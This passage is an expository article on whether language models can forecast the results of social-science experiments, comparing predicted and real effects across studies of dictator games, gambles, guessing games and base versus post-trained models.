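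Take an invented experiment in which half the participants read a message about tax evasion, and everyone then rates how wrong it is to hide income, from 0 to 100. Four simulated participants might answer like this:

| Profile | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 86 |
| D | 70 | 76 |
| Average | 70 | 78 |

The predicted effect of the message is 78 − 70 = 8 points. Suppose real participants average 55 without the message and 59 with it, a real effect of 4 points. To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual answers spread. If the SD here is 20 points, the real effect is 0.2 SD and the predicted effect is 0.4 SD.

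The simulated participants in this example are 15 points too strict about tax evasion without the message and 19 points too strict with it, yet the effect is only 4 points off. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the real averages without and with the message, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ the model's level errors in the two conditions. Then

$$\text{predicted effect} = (h_1 + b_1) - (h_0 + b_0) = (h_1 - h_0) + (b_1 - b_0).$$

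If the model's error is the same in both conditions, $b_1 - b_0$ is zero and the error cancels out of the predicted effect. A model could therefore greatly overestimate how kind people are and still predict every effect perfectly.

Something similar happened when GPT-4 forecast how the verb changes behaviour in the all-or-nothing dictator games. It overestimated altruism by about 25 points with both "give" and "steal", but it predicted that altruism would be 22.5 points higher with "steal" than with "give", close to the real difference of 21. The forecast would have been useful for choosing between the two wordings, but badly misleading about how many people act selfishly. The bias isn't always constant, though. GPT-4 also predicted that "boost" would produce 4.4 points more altruism than "give", when it produced 3.5 points less. If the real effect is small, a small difference between the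 errors for the two verbs is enough to reverse the sign of the predicted effect.

### GPT-4 against the published results

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported r = 0.85 for a slightly different archive with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed the data released with the *Nature* article and found r = 0.81 for the 156 comparisons where the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

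For unpublished experiments that could not have been in the training data, the preprint reported a correlation of r = 0.90. The published article also found high correlations for experiments not published or posted by the cutoff date, and for prominent open-weight models. This makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 was mostly reproducing results from its training data. That data presumably included earlier work on the same subjects, but human experts also use earlier work, and it is a legitimate basis for forecasts. This reliance suggests trusting the forecasts less where the earlier literature is thin or, as in research on dishonesty, partly fraudulent.

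The researchers also collected forecasts from people. According to the economist Steve Bickley, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the people's pooled forecasts, and combining the two was more accurate than either alone. He adds that accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, with some differences favouring white and Republican samples.

But GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects by a factor of about two. Human forecasters made the same mistake, as taz points out. Ranking the effects well is still enough for choosing which messages to test in an expensive trial, and for some harmful purposes. The researchers examined whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model may refuse to write such posts and still help someone choose among existing ones.

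A second archive contained 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total (the preprint had nine megastudies and 346 effects). Forecasts correlated less strongly with the results than in the main archive, but about as strongly as the pooled forecasts of experts. One possible reason for the weaker correlations is that some of these studies were field experiments, and conduct may be harder to forecast than survey answers. Another is that the interventions in a megastudy usually all aim at the same result, so their effects may be closer together and harder to rank.

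### Why doubling every effect matters

A forecaster can rank every treatment correctly and still be no closer to the true effects than someone who always predicts no effect. Suppose a forecaster always predicts twice the true effect $\tau$. The correlation between the predictions and the true effects is 1, but the size of each error is $|2\tau - \tau| = |\tau|$, the same as for a prediction of no effect, $|0 - \tau| = |\tau|$.

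Shao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4's raw predictions for the 156 comparisons had a mean squared error only 10% lower than always predicting zero. When they shrank the predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments, the reduction rose to 66%. GPT-4's predictions evidently contain a lot of information, but working out the right factor requires results from real participants.

The same problem affects claims that a simulated effect "matches" the human one. A common test is whether the difference between the two is reliably smaller than some margin. With a margin of 0.20 SD, 58 of GPT-4's 156 predictions passed. In 42 of those cases, a prediction of zero would also have passed, because the human effect was small and precisely measured. Predicting zero would have failed in the other 16. A model that didn't respond to the treatments would have matched only about 1.6 of those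 16 by chance, so GPT-4 did pick up real effects, but the test showed this far less often than the 58 matches suggest.

Shao and colleagues then tested a current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments about social norms. In one, with 4,003 American participants, the treatment group learned that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming (a prescriptive norm). In the other, climate-change believers in 11 countries learned how widespread such views were in their own countries. The effects Sonnet predicted on people's intentions matched the human effects on three of four preregistered targets, but predicting no effect would have matched on all four.

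The message shifted real participants' beliefs about the norm by 0.351 SD, but simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065 SD. GPT-4 had exaggerated effects, while this newer model understated one. A researcher who looked only at the three matches on intentions would have missed the difference in beliefs.

The test also shows that recall can be partial. Sonnet recognised the American experiment in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the published figure when the researchers asked for it.

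### Experts, famous field experiments and new trials in economics

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 human experts to forecast the findings of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. In a second experiment, people from a university subject pool made more accurate forecasts when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4. GPT-4's result is impressive, but all the effects came from a single project, and a difference of 0.02 between two correlations is too small to show that the model forecast better than the experts.

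Replications of published experiments exaggerate effects, as the *Nature* study did. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 in place of people. Between 73% and 81% of the main effects replicated, but only 46–63% of the interaction effects, in which one factor changes the influence of another. The simulated effects were consistently larger than the original ones, and many were statistically significant where the original effects were not.

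In field experiments, researchers observe people in their ordinary surroundings, so forecasting the results is closer to forecasting what people do. An automated system extracted the details of field experiments from published articles, mostly in economics, and had a language model choose the likely outcome of each. *The AI interviewer* reports an accuracy of about 78% over 276 experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports the same accuracy over 319 experiments, a larger number perhaps because the collection grew, and adds that the model did worse on studies about gender or set outside Western countries. Because the experiments had already been published, many of them in prominent journals, the model may have remembered some of the results rather than predicted them. Picking the right outcome from a list also gives little information about the size of the effect.

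Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, addresses both problems. She collected the plans that economists had posted on public registries before their trials and linked them to results first made public in 2026. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the plans alone, each naming the intervention, the outcome and the people concerned, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. The models then forecast the effects without web access, and Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its developer's stated knowledge cutoff.

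This differs from the *Nature* study in method as well as subject. GPT-4 had to answer as one invented person after another, whereas Vivalt's models read the description of a trial and forecast its effect directly.

Most of the 14,103 questions did not match a unique number in the finished papers. After screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained, and 862 of them, from 21 papers, were recent enough for every model. The table gives the mean squared error on those 21 papers, in squared SD.

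| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Astra's error is 47% lower than if it had always predicted zero. Half of its forecasts missed by less than 0.053 SD, or about one point on the 100-point scale in the tax example. The doubling has also mostly gone: a line fitted through forecasts and reported effects had a slope of 0.86 for Astra and Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Fable 5, where 1 would be ideal. The models also gave a range for each effect, and the real effect fell within that range about as often as it should. Vivalt sees the results as a rather sobering comment on economics too, since it's not obvious what is gained from research whose results are so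 easy to predict.

Some results may still have leaked into the training data, for example through a conference talk. When Vivalt prompted the models for any results they recalled, they gave none for the papers she kept, but did for some she had excluded because of earlier publicity. She also found that a few badly forecast papers account for much of the total error. Papers whose results leaked would have suspiciously small forecast errors, and removing one of them barely changes the average error.

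Economics trials often measure behavior. Two of the studies in her collection, for instance, concern school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. But her overall error figure combines every kind of outcome, so it can't show whether the models forecast what people do as well as they forecast what people say.

### Training a model on past experiments

Training a model on real participants' responses can also improve simulated participants. One group of researchers assembled SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social-science experiments, and used it to fine-tune (train further) a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. On experiments outside its training data, the fine-tuned model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. When the training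 data included some conditions of an experiment, its predictions for the remaining conditions improved by 71%. Fine-tuning also reduced the difference in accuracy between demographic groups by 10.6%.

So a small open model with the right data can outperform a much larger general one. The 71% figure applies to a common situation, in which a researcher has tested three versions of a message and wants to know how a fourth would do. These scores all measure how closely the simulated answers resemble human answers, whereas the *Nature* study and Vivalt scored the predicted effects. A model can improve on one of these measures without improving on the other.

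### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

The errors in the predicted levels cancelled in the tax example, but such errors can also add up and give the predicted effect the wrong sign. For example, if people average 50 without a message and 53 with it, and a model predicts 52 and 48, each prediction is within 5 points of the real average, but the predicted effect is −4 instead of +3.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how often realistic answers come with accurate estimates of treatment effects. They used a climate-change experiment with 11 interventions and 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant from a profile and predicted belief in climate change, support for climate policy, and environmental action. Of these outcomes,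 only environmental action is conduct. Li and Ji compared the models with two standard regressions fitted to human data.

| Average error (points out of 100) | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Effects of the interventions | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting the effects were twice as large. Across countries, accuracy in predicting answers and accuracy in predicting effects had a correlation of only 0.10. Both kinds of error were largest for action.

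Li and Ji then looked for the prompt that produced the most realistic answers, as a careful researcher without experimental results would. For all three models, that was the prompt with examples from similar respondents. But it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's error about the effects on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their sense of obligation, made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine cases, but a researcher choosing by realism would not have picked it.

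GPT-4o-mini also greatly overestimated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among simulated ones. It rose to 0.75 with the prompt about values, so the prompt that gave the best predictions of the effects also produced the least realistic participants. When Li and Ji edited three of the interventions to argue against climate action, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as expected, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. When they told the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes do, its predictions improved for one intervention, were no better or worse for another and became much worse for the third.

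This is a strong objection to validating simulated participants by how human they sound, and it applies to the SocSci210 results as reported. It is weaker against the *Nature* study and Vivalt's, which compared predicted effects with real ones and found a good deal of accuracy. Li and Ji's three models are also small and dated. But the objection stands where people would most like to use a simulation, which is when no human experiment exists to check it against.

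### Changing one letter

An experimental treatment is sometimes only a few words long, so a model's predictions have to change when a few words change the meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue that models' predictions often fail to do so. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios. Schröder and colleagues slightly reworded 30 of these scenarios to change their meaning. The table shows the average ratings by people and by GPT-4o-mini for five of the reworded scenarios, where negative numbers mean immoral and positive numbers mean moral.

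| Original → altered wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves → before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Broke a wounded combatant's hand to gain information → took his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
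| Copied a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

Changing "shame" to "shave", considered as an experimental treatment, shifted people's ratings by 3.42 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.08. The model rated shaving an old man almost as harshly as humiliating him. In the last two rows, its ratings shifted slightly more than people's did, so it does respond to some small changes. The researchers also report notable discrepancies in other models, including Centaur, even though Centaur was trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

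Their explanation is that a model learns from sequences of words, so it should cope with new text that looks like its training data but may not cope with text that looks similar and means something different. Experiments worth running usually are new in meaning, so a model may not forecast their results well.

The test used moral ratings, which are closer to judgments of what is right than to forecasts. A model might misjudge the mosquito and still forecast that most people would see nothing wrong in leaving it behind, since it could approach the two questions differently. The altered sentences are also deliberately odd, and hardly any real treatment involves aliens or elderly insects. The trials in Vivalt's study are better evidence of whether models can handle experiments that are new to them, because researchers want to forecast trials like these. Results from one small model from 2024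 also don't show how GPT-6 Astra reads. Still, the result is a good reason to be wary of a forecast that depends on a single word.

### Using forecasts alongside people

Schröder and colleagues recommend validating a model against human responses for every new application. Taken strictly, this seems to defeat the purpose of simulating them, as some critics they cite have argued, because anyone who has collected the human responses no longer needs the simulated ones. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz on the *Nature* study, worried that simulated results could end up in the data for the next simulations and that research would slowly degenerate.

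One reply is to collect fewer human responses and use the model to get more out of them. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, call replacing participants with simulated ones unreliable and study ways of combining the two. In the simplest version, the model predicts the answers of $n$ people who really took part and of a much larger group of $N$ people who didn't. The estimate is

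$$\bar f_N + (\bar y_n - \bar f_n),$$

where $\bar f_N$ is the average prediction for the large group, $\bar f_n$ the average prediction for the participants and $\bar y_n$ their average real answer. Suppose 200 participants give 28% of their money away on average, while the model predicted 42% for them and 43% for 10,000 similar people. The estimate is 43 + (28 − 42) = 29%. The model's optimism appears in both predictions and drops out, so this method, unlike a bare simulation, can correct a level as well as an effect.

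The gain depends on whether the model can predict which participants will give more and which less. If it can, the estimate is more precise than the average of 200 people alone, because the large group reduces the effect of chance in who was sampled. If it can't, the predictions add only noise. Models may so far be poor at predicting these individual differences. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a new study in which digital twins, models set up to copy particular individuals, did not reproduce those individuals' views.

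## Do models expect people to be too rational or too kind?

GPT-4 overestimated people's kindness, predicting that players in the dictator game would give away 42.4% of their money, which is more than people do. In questions about gambling, language models overestimate how well people calculate, which looks like a different mistake. The two errors are hard to reconcile, because a player who calculates perfectly and cares only about money gives nothing away.

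### Predicting which gamble people take

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff over many plays. In a problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble has the higher expected value:

$$0.8 \times 4000 + 0.2 \times 0 = 3200 > 3000.$$

Yet four in five respondents to this hypothetical question took the certain money. That may be sensible, since the first 3,000 pounds may matter more to someone than the next 1,000. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses "rational" narrowly to mean choosing the option with the higher expected value.

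Their human data came from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems like this one. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Liu and colleagues kept the 9,831 problems in which participants saw all the probabilities and received feedback. They described each problem to a model as a choice between two gambling machines and asked which machine a person would choose, what percentage of people would choose each, or which machine the model itself would choose. In some prompts they asked for only an answer, and in others they told the model to think step by step.

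The table shows how closely the answers to the question about one person followed people's real choices and the higher expected value (Spearman correlations).

| Model | Bare answer: people | Bare answer: expected value | Step by step: people | Step by step: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | not run | 0.58 | 0.76 |
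| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Reasoned answers were always a single A or B, so the last column converts easily to percentages. GPT-4o predicted that the person would pass up the option with the higher expected value in only 2.8% of problems. People did so in 25.8% of problems, a figure that appears to count the majority's choice in each one.

Asking the model to predict one person's choice exaggerates the error somewhat, because an answer of A or B doesn't show how likely the model thinks each choice is. When GPT-4o instead reasoned and then estimated percentages, its estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value and 0.58 with people's choices, so the bias towards expected value is weaker but still there. GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value. For gambles, its forecasts and its own choices were nearly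 the same, unlike in the burglary cases.

The bias depends on whether the model reasons before answering. Answers given without reasoning followed expected value less closely than people did. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to these answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and the best fit was a mixture in which the model mostly took probabilities at face value but sometimes ignored them, treating a 5% chance the same as a 95% chance.

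The prompts may also have encouraged the bias, because they said that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally would predict the option with the highest expected value. The payment rule also meant that a choice counted as irrational could earn participants more on average, because they received 10% of their winnings as a bonus and simply got no bonus if they lost. Suppose one machine pays 5 dollars for certain and the other wins or loses 20 dollars with equal probability. The second has an expected value of zero, so choosing it counts as irrational, but its average bonus is 1 dollar, compared with 50 cents for the first.

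GPT-4o predicted less calculating choices when Liu and colleagues asked it what a monkey would choose. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with expected value, compared with about 0.97 when it predicted the choices of men and women of various ages. The monkey predictions also correlated more strongly with real people's choices (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55).

### Working out what someone likes from what they chose

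People, too, expect others to be rational. In a 2017 experiment, Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp showed participants 47 choices that someone had made between bags of differently coloured candies. Participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular colour. A standard theory of how an observer should do this starts with a rule for choosing,

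$$P(\text{choose bag } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}},$$

where $U_j$ is the total value of the candies in bag $j$ to the person choosing. Better bags get chosen more often, but not always. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the choice to the values.

As an invented example, suppose a person either loves black candies (value 3) or likes them (value 1). Both are equally likely beforehand, and every other candy has value 1.

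| Observed choice | Probability if they love black | Probability if they merely like it | Chance that they love black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a black candy, the only bag on offer | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Took black over one red | 0.88 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Took black over a red and a brown | 0.73 | 0.27 | 73% |

Giving up two candies to get one is stronger evidence that someone likes that candy than giving up one, and taking the only bag on offer is no evidence. People's rankings followed this reasoning closely, with a correlation of 0.98.

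Liu and colleagues gave their five models the same choices in pairs. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated 0.97 with people's and 0.95 with the theory's. In a harder version, the bags held electric shocks, so a fuller bag was worse, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.87 with people's. GPT-4o therefore interprets choices much as people do, even though it predicts those choices badly.

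This makes simulated participants harder to check. If readers also expect others to choose rationally, simulated participants that choose too rationally will look human to them. A 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people expected others to follow expected value more closely than they did themselves when choosing between gambles. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices in their gambles, so we don't know whether GPT-4o overestimates people's rationality more than people do.

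### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the number-guessing game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others work this out and guess 33, the best guess is about 22. Repeating this reasoning lowers the best guess to about 15 and eventually to 0, the Nash equilibrium. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual theory of how people play, in which each player assumes that the others reason through fewer steps. In Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment, students guessed 36.7 on average.

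Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of the game 50 times each. The models almost always guessed lower than people had, and the researchers concluded that models credit their opponents with more sophistication than human players do. They inferred this from the guesses and never asked the models what they expected their opponents to do.

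But a low guess can also come from an accurate forecast. A player who knows that students average 36.7 should guess well below that in order to win. If the other 17 players average $m$, the best guess $x$, which itself counts towards the average, satisfies

$$x = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{17m + x}{18}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{34}{52}\,m \approx 0.65\,m.$$

The table gives this best reply for three of the versions, all with 18 players, next to the models' average guesses.

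| Opponents | People's average | Best reply | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various faculties | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

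A guess below the best reply means the model expected people to reason more than they did, and a guess above it means the model expected them to reason less. The models expected too much reasoning in 8 of the 15 cases and too little in 7. Llama always expected too much. GPT-4o was nearly right about Nagel's students and underestimated the conference audience. This assumes the models were trying to win. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) gives some support for this assumption, since models that were told how far their opponents reason generally chose a fitting reply.

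This result is harder to interpret because the prompt also told the model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents. If a model took this as an instruction to play like them, it should have guessed people's average, and 13 of the 15 guesses were below that. So the game shows that these models are poor stand-ins for human players. It is much weaker evidence that they overrate their opponents than HSE University's own summary suggests. That summary, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, describes models playing "too smart" and losing.

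The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. In a version with 24 players, GPT-4o guessed 8.6 on average against people with high scores on a test of careful thinking and 30.4 against people with low scores. But the models' own reasoning was flawed. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose whatever the opponent guesses. Against a first-year economics student, the models' average guesses still ranged from 18.7 to 26.0.

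Model size also mattered. Across five Llama models, the average guess in the game against Nagel's students fell from 53 to 18 as size increased from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the gambles, stronger models' reasoned forecasts were also closer to expected value. But the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of choice. Alekseenko and colleagues point out that models reasoned less deeply than people in a game about requesting money. Each new generation therefore won't necessarily be a worse model of human beings.

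### How newer models shop

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on 140,000 choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. It asked the models only to make their own choices, not to predict what people would choose.

The study tests a theory of how context affects people. Someone choosing jam values each jar at

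$$u = \alpha_Q \, q - \alpha_P \, p,$$

where $q$ is quality, $p$ is price and the two weights depend on the situation. In an organic farm shop, jam seems like a treat, so people pay more attention to quality and less to price. In a convenience store, they do the opposite. The researchers described situations of both kinds, such as buying a small reward for oneself or making an ordinary purchase.

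Every model chose the better product more often when the purchase was framed as a treat than when it was framed as practical, and the average model did so more than twice as often. People shift in the same direction. The theory predicts that the treat framing makes buyers less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. To test this, the researchers slightly varied prices and qualities for the ten models whose answer probabilities they could read. Only 26% of the combinations of model and situation changed as predicted on both. Another 12% changed in the opposite way on both, and the rest changed as predicted on only one.

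Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and earlier findings about people but didn't test people on the same products, so the 26% means little if the theory is wrong about people. The shift in the models' choices is harder to dismiss, and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably remove it. Context may therefore easily sway a 2026 model's own choices, which is very different from what GPT-4o did with gambles. The study doesn't show whether the model also expects people to be swayed.

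Newer models' forecasts may well be more realistic than their choices, as they were in Huang and colleagues' games, some of which involved risk.

### Rational and selfish are different things

A gamble tests how well people pursue what they want, but not whether they are selfish, because nobody else is affected. The dictator game tests almost only selfishness, because it requires no calculation. A model could therefore overestimate both people's rationality in gambles and their generosity in the dictator game without inconsistency.

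GPT-4 does not expect people to maximise their own money in every situation. A model that did would predict too little giving in the dictator game, and GPT-4 predicted too much. o3-mini came closer to expecting pure self-interest in Lu and colleagues' games, but they had told it to maximise its own points, and it may have assumed that everyone else had the same instruction.

The word "rational" can also cause confusion here. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) counts cooperating as rational in its "collective rationality" category, and reports that models are more inclined to cooperate than people. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, cooperating would count as irrational for a selfish player.

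### Do forecasts drift towards an ideal?

One idea would explain both errors. Each setting has an accepted ideal, which is to maximise for gambles and to share for gifts, and a model's forecast may lie somewhere between what people do and that ideal. If $h$ is what people do, $i$ the ideal and $f$ the forecast, then

$$f = h + \lambda (i - h),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 (an accurate forecast) and 1 (a forecast of perfection). For dictators, taking an equal split as the ideal gives $\lambda = (42.4 - 30.6)/(50 - 30.6) \approx 0.61$. For gambles, people's majority chose the higher expected value in about 74% of problems and GPT-4o predicted this in about 97%, so $\lambda \approx 0.89$. Two numbers can't confirm the idea, since any forecast that errs on the side of the ideal without overshooting it gives a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

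The closest research is on a slightly different question. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average amount of an activity, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. In one run, it put average television viewing at 3.5 hours a day and the ideal at 2. Its first number was 2.5, two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal.

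Over 36 topics, the first number was on the ideal side of the average in 24 cases, more than chance would easily produce. Several of the topics were moral:

| Topic | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told in a week | 8.46 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.88 |
| Calories eaten in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |

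The last row shows the problem with this result, because 3.7 calories a day is neither normal nor ideal. GPT-4 seems to have tended to answer with a number near 3 whatever the unit, and 25 of its 36 averages were between 2.4 and 4. A program that always answered 3 would have landed on the ideal side in 26 of the 36 cases, two more than GPT-4.

The researchers' other experiment is more convincing. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn around an average of 45. In one version the prompt called the hobby healthy and gave better grades to longer hours, and in another it gave better grades to shorter ones. When asked for a number that came to mind, GPT-4 gave answers that shifted significantly towards the hours with better grades. The hobby was new, so neither memory nor a favourite small number explains this well. The published version, *A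 Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), extends the claim to public health and economic trends and describes a model's answers as part description and part prescription.

However, when they asked GPT-4 for the average hours of glubbing, it answered accurately whether the better grades went to more hours or fewer. The pull towards the ideal affected the number that came to mind but not the description of the average. Forecasts, such as the one Capraro and colleagues requested about 1,000 people, are also descriptions, so this theory doesn't explain why GPT-4 overestimated how much people gave. The theory fits simulated participants better, because each gives one spontaneous answer.

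Even there, another explanation is possible. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to pick evenly among several options, more than 94% of their answers were the same option. A model that can't spread its answers across options will misrepresent people whether or not the option it repeats is an ideal.

### What would refute the idea

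The idea that forecasts drift towards an ideal is worth testing only if the researcher establishes the ideal before seeing the forecasts, for example by asking which choice is right. Otherwise, any result can be made to fit. GPT-4o predicted that 63% of responders in the ultimatum game would accept an unequal split, but 91% did. This underestimate supports the idea if the ideal is to resist unfairness, but contradicts it if the ideal is to take the money.

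Some evidence already counts against the idea that models' predictions are pulled towards a moral ideal. GPT-4 expected too few dictators to split equally and far too many to give everything. If the ideal were an equal split, GPT-4 should have expected too many equal splits. The ideal would therefore have to be giving everything, but models don't do that when they play the dictator themselves. A forecaster pulled towards honesty would also be unlikely to predict that two-thirds of students cheat on an exam.

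A proper test would cover several dozen settings with known human results. For each, researchers would ask the model what is right and what people will do, in separate conversations. If the idea is right, the forecasts should err toward the model's own stated ideal in nearly every setting, and the errors should be larger where people fall further short of that ideal. Frequent errors in the other direction would refute the idea. So would errors that stay the same when a change of context reverses the ideal, for instance when the dictator is dividing a charity's money and the recipient is a wealthy stranger.

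The test should also distinguish models whose forecasts lean towards ideals from models that repeat popular beliefs about people. People expect others to choose sensibly between gambles and to split money equally, so a model that had learned these beliefs would make similar mistakes. A new situation where people underestimate others' honesty, as the public did with the lost wallets, would separate the two explanations. A model that leans towards ideals would forecast too much honesty there, and one that repeats popular beliefs would forecast too little.

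The source of any ideals is also unclear. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, 2025) lists the training text and human feedback as possible sources, which the team has separated only coarsely. Liu and colleagues suspect both, because editors remove mistakes in reasoning from books and articles, and people who rate chatbots may reward answers that match what they expect of others rather than what others do.

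## Base models and post-trained models as predictors of human choices

If post-training makes a model expect people to be kinder or more rational than they are, the base model should predict their choices better than the post-trained one. Shapira and colleagues tested this on 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families, including Llama, Qwen and OLMo. Both models in each pair predicted the same 10,050 human decisions.

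The decisions come from four kinds of repeated game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that usually loses value every round. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller propose prices, and either can give up and trade with someone else at no profit. In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product to a buyer in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer decides whether to trust the description. The matrix games are ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

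### From the probability of a word to a correlation

The researchers took each forecast from the model's rescaled probabilities for the next word. Every prompt ends with an unfinished line of computer-readable text, the label "decision" followed by an opening quotation mark, so the next word should be "accept" or "reject". A model's score in a game is the correlation between its probabilities for "accept" and the participants' decisions, coded as 1 or 0. Here is an invented example with four decisions.

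| Decision | Participant | Base model's forecast | Post-trained model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted (1) | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | Accepted (1) | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | Refused (0) | 30% | 97% |
| 4 | Refused (0) | 50% | 94% |

In this example, the base model's correlation (r) with people's choices is 0.83. The post-trained model predicts acceptance nearly every time, and the small differences between its predictions are mostly in the wrong direction, so its r is −0.59. Real scores were much lower, and no model reached 0.5 in bargaining, partly because r can't go as high when it is measured on single decisions.

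### How often the base model won

A comparison counted only if both models put at least 80% of their probability on the decision words and at least one of them had an r of 0.3 or more. Of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in each of four kinds of game), 235 met both conditions.

| Game | Human decisions | Base wins : post-trained wins | Without the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 : 4 | 100 : 20 |
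| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 : 4 | 87 : 33 |
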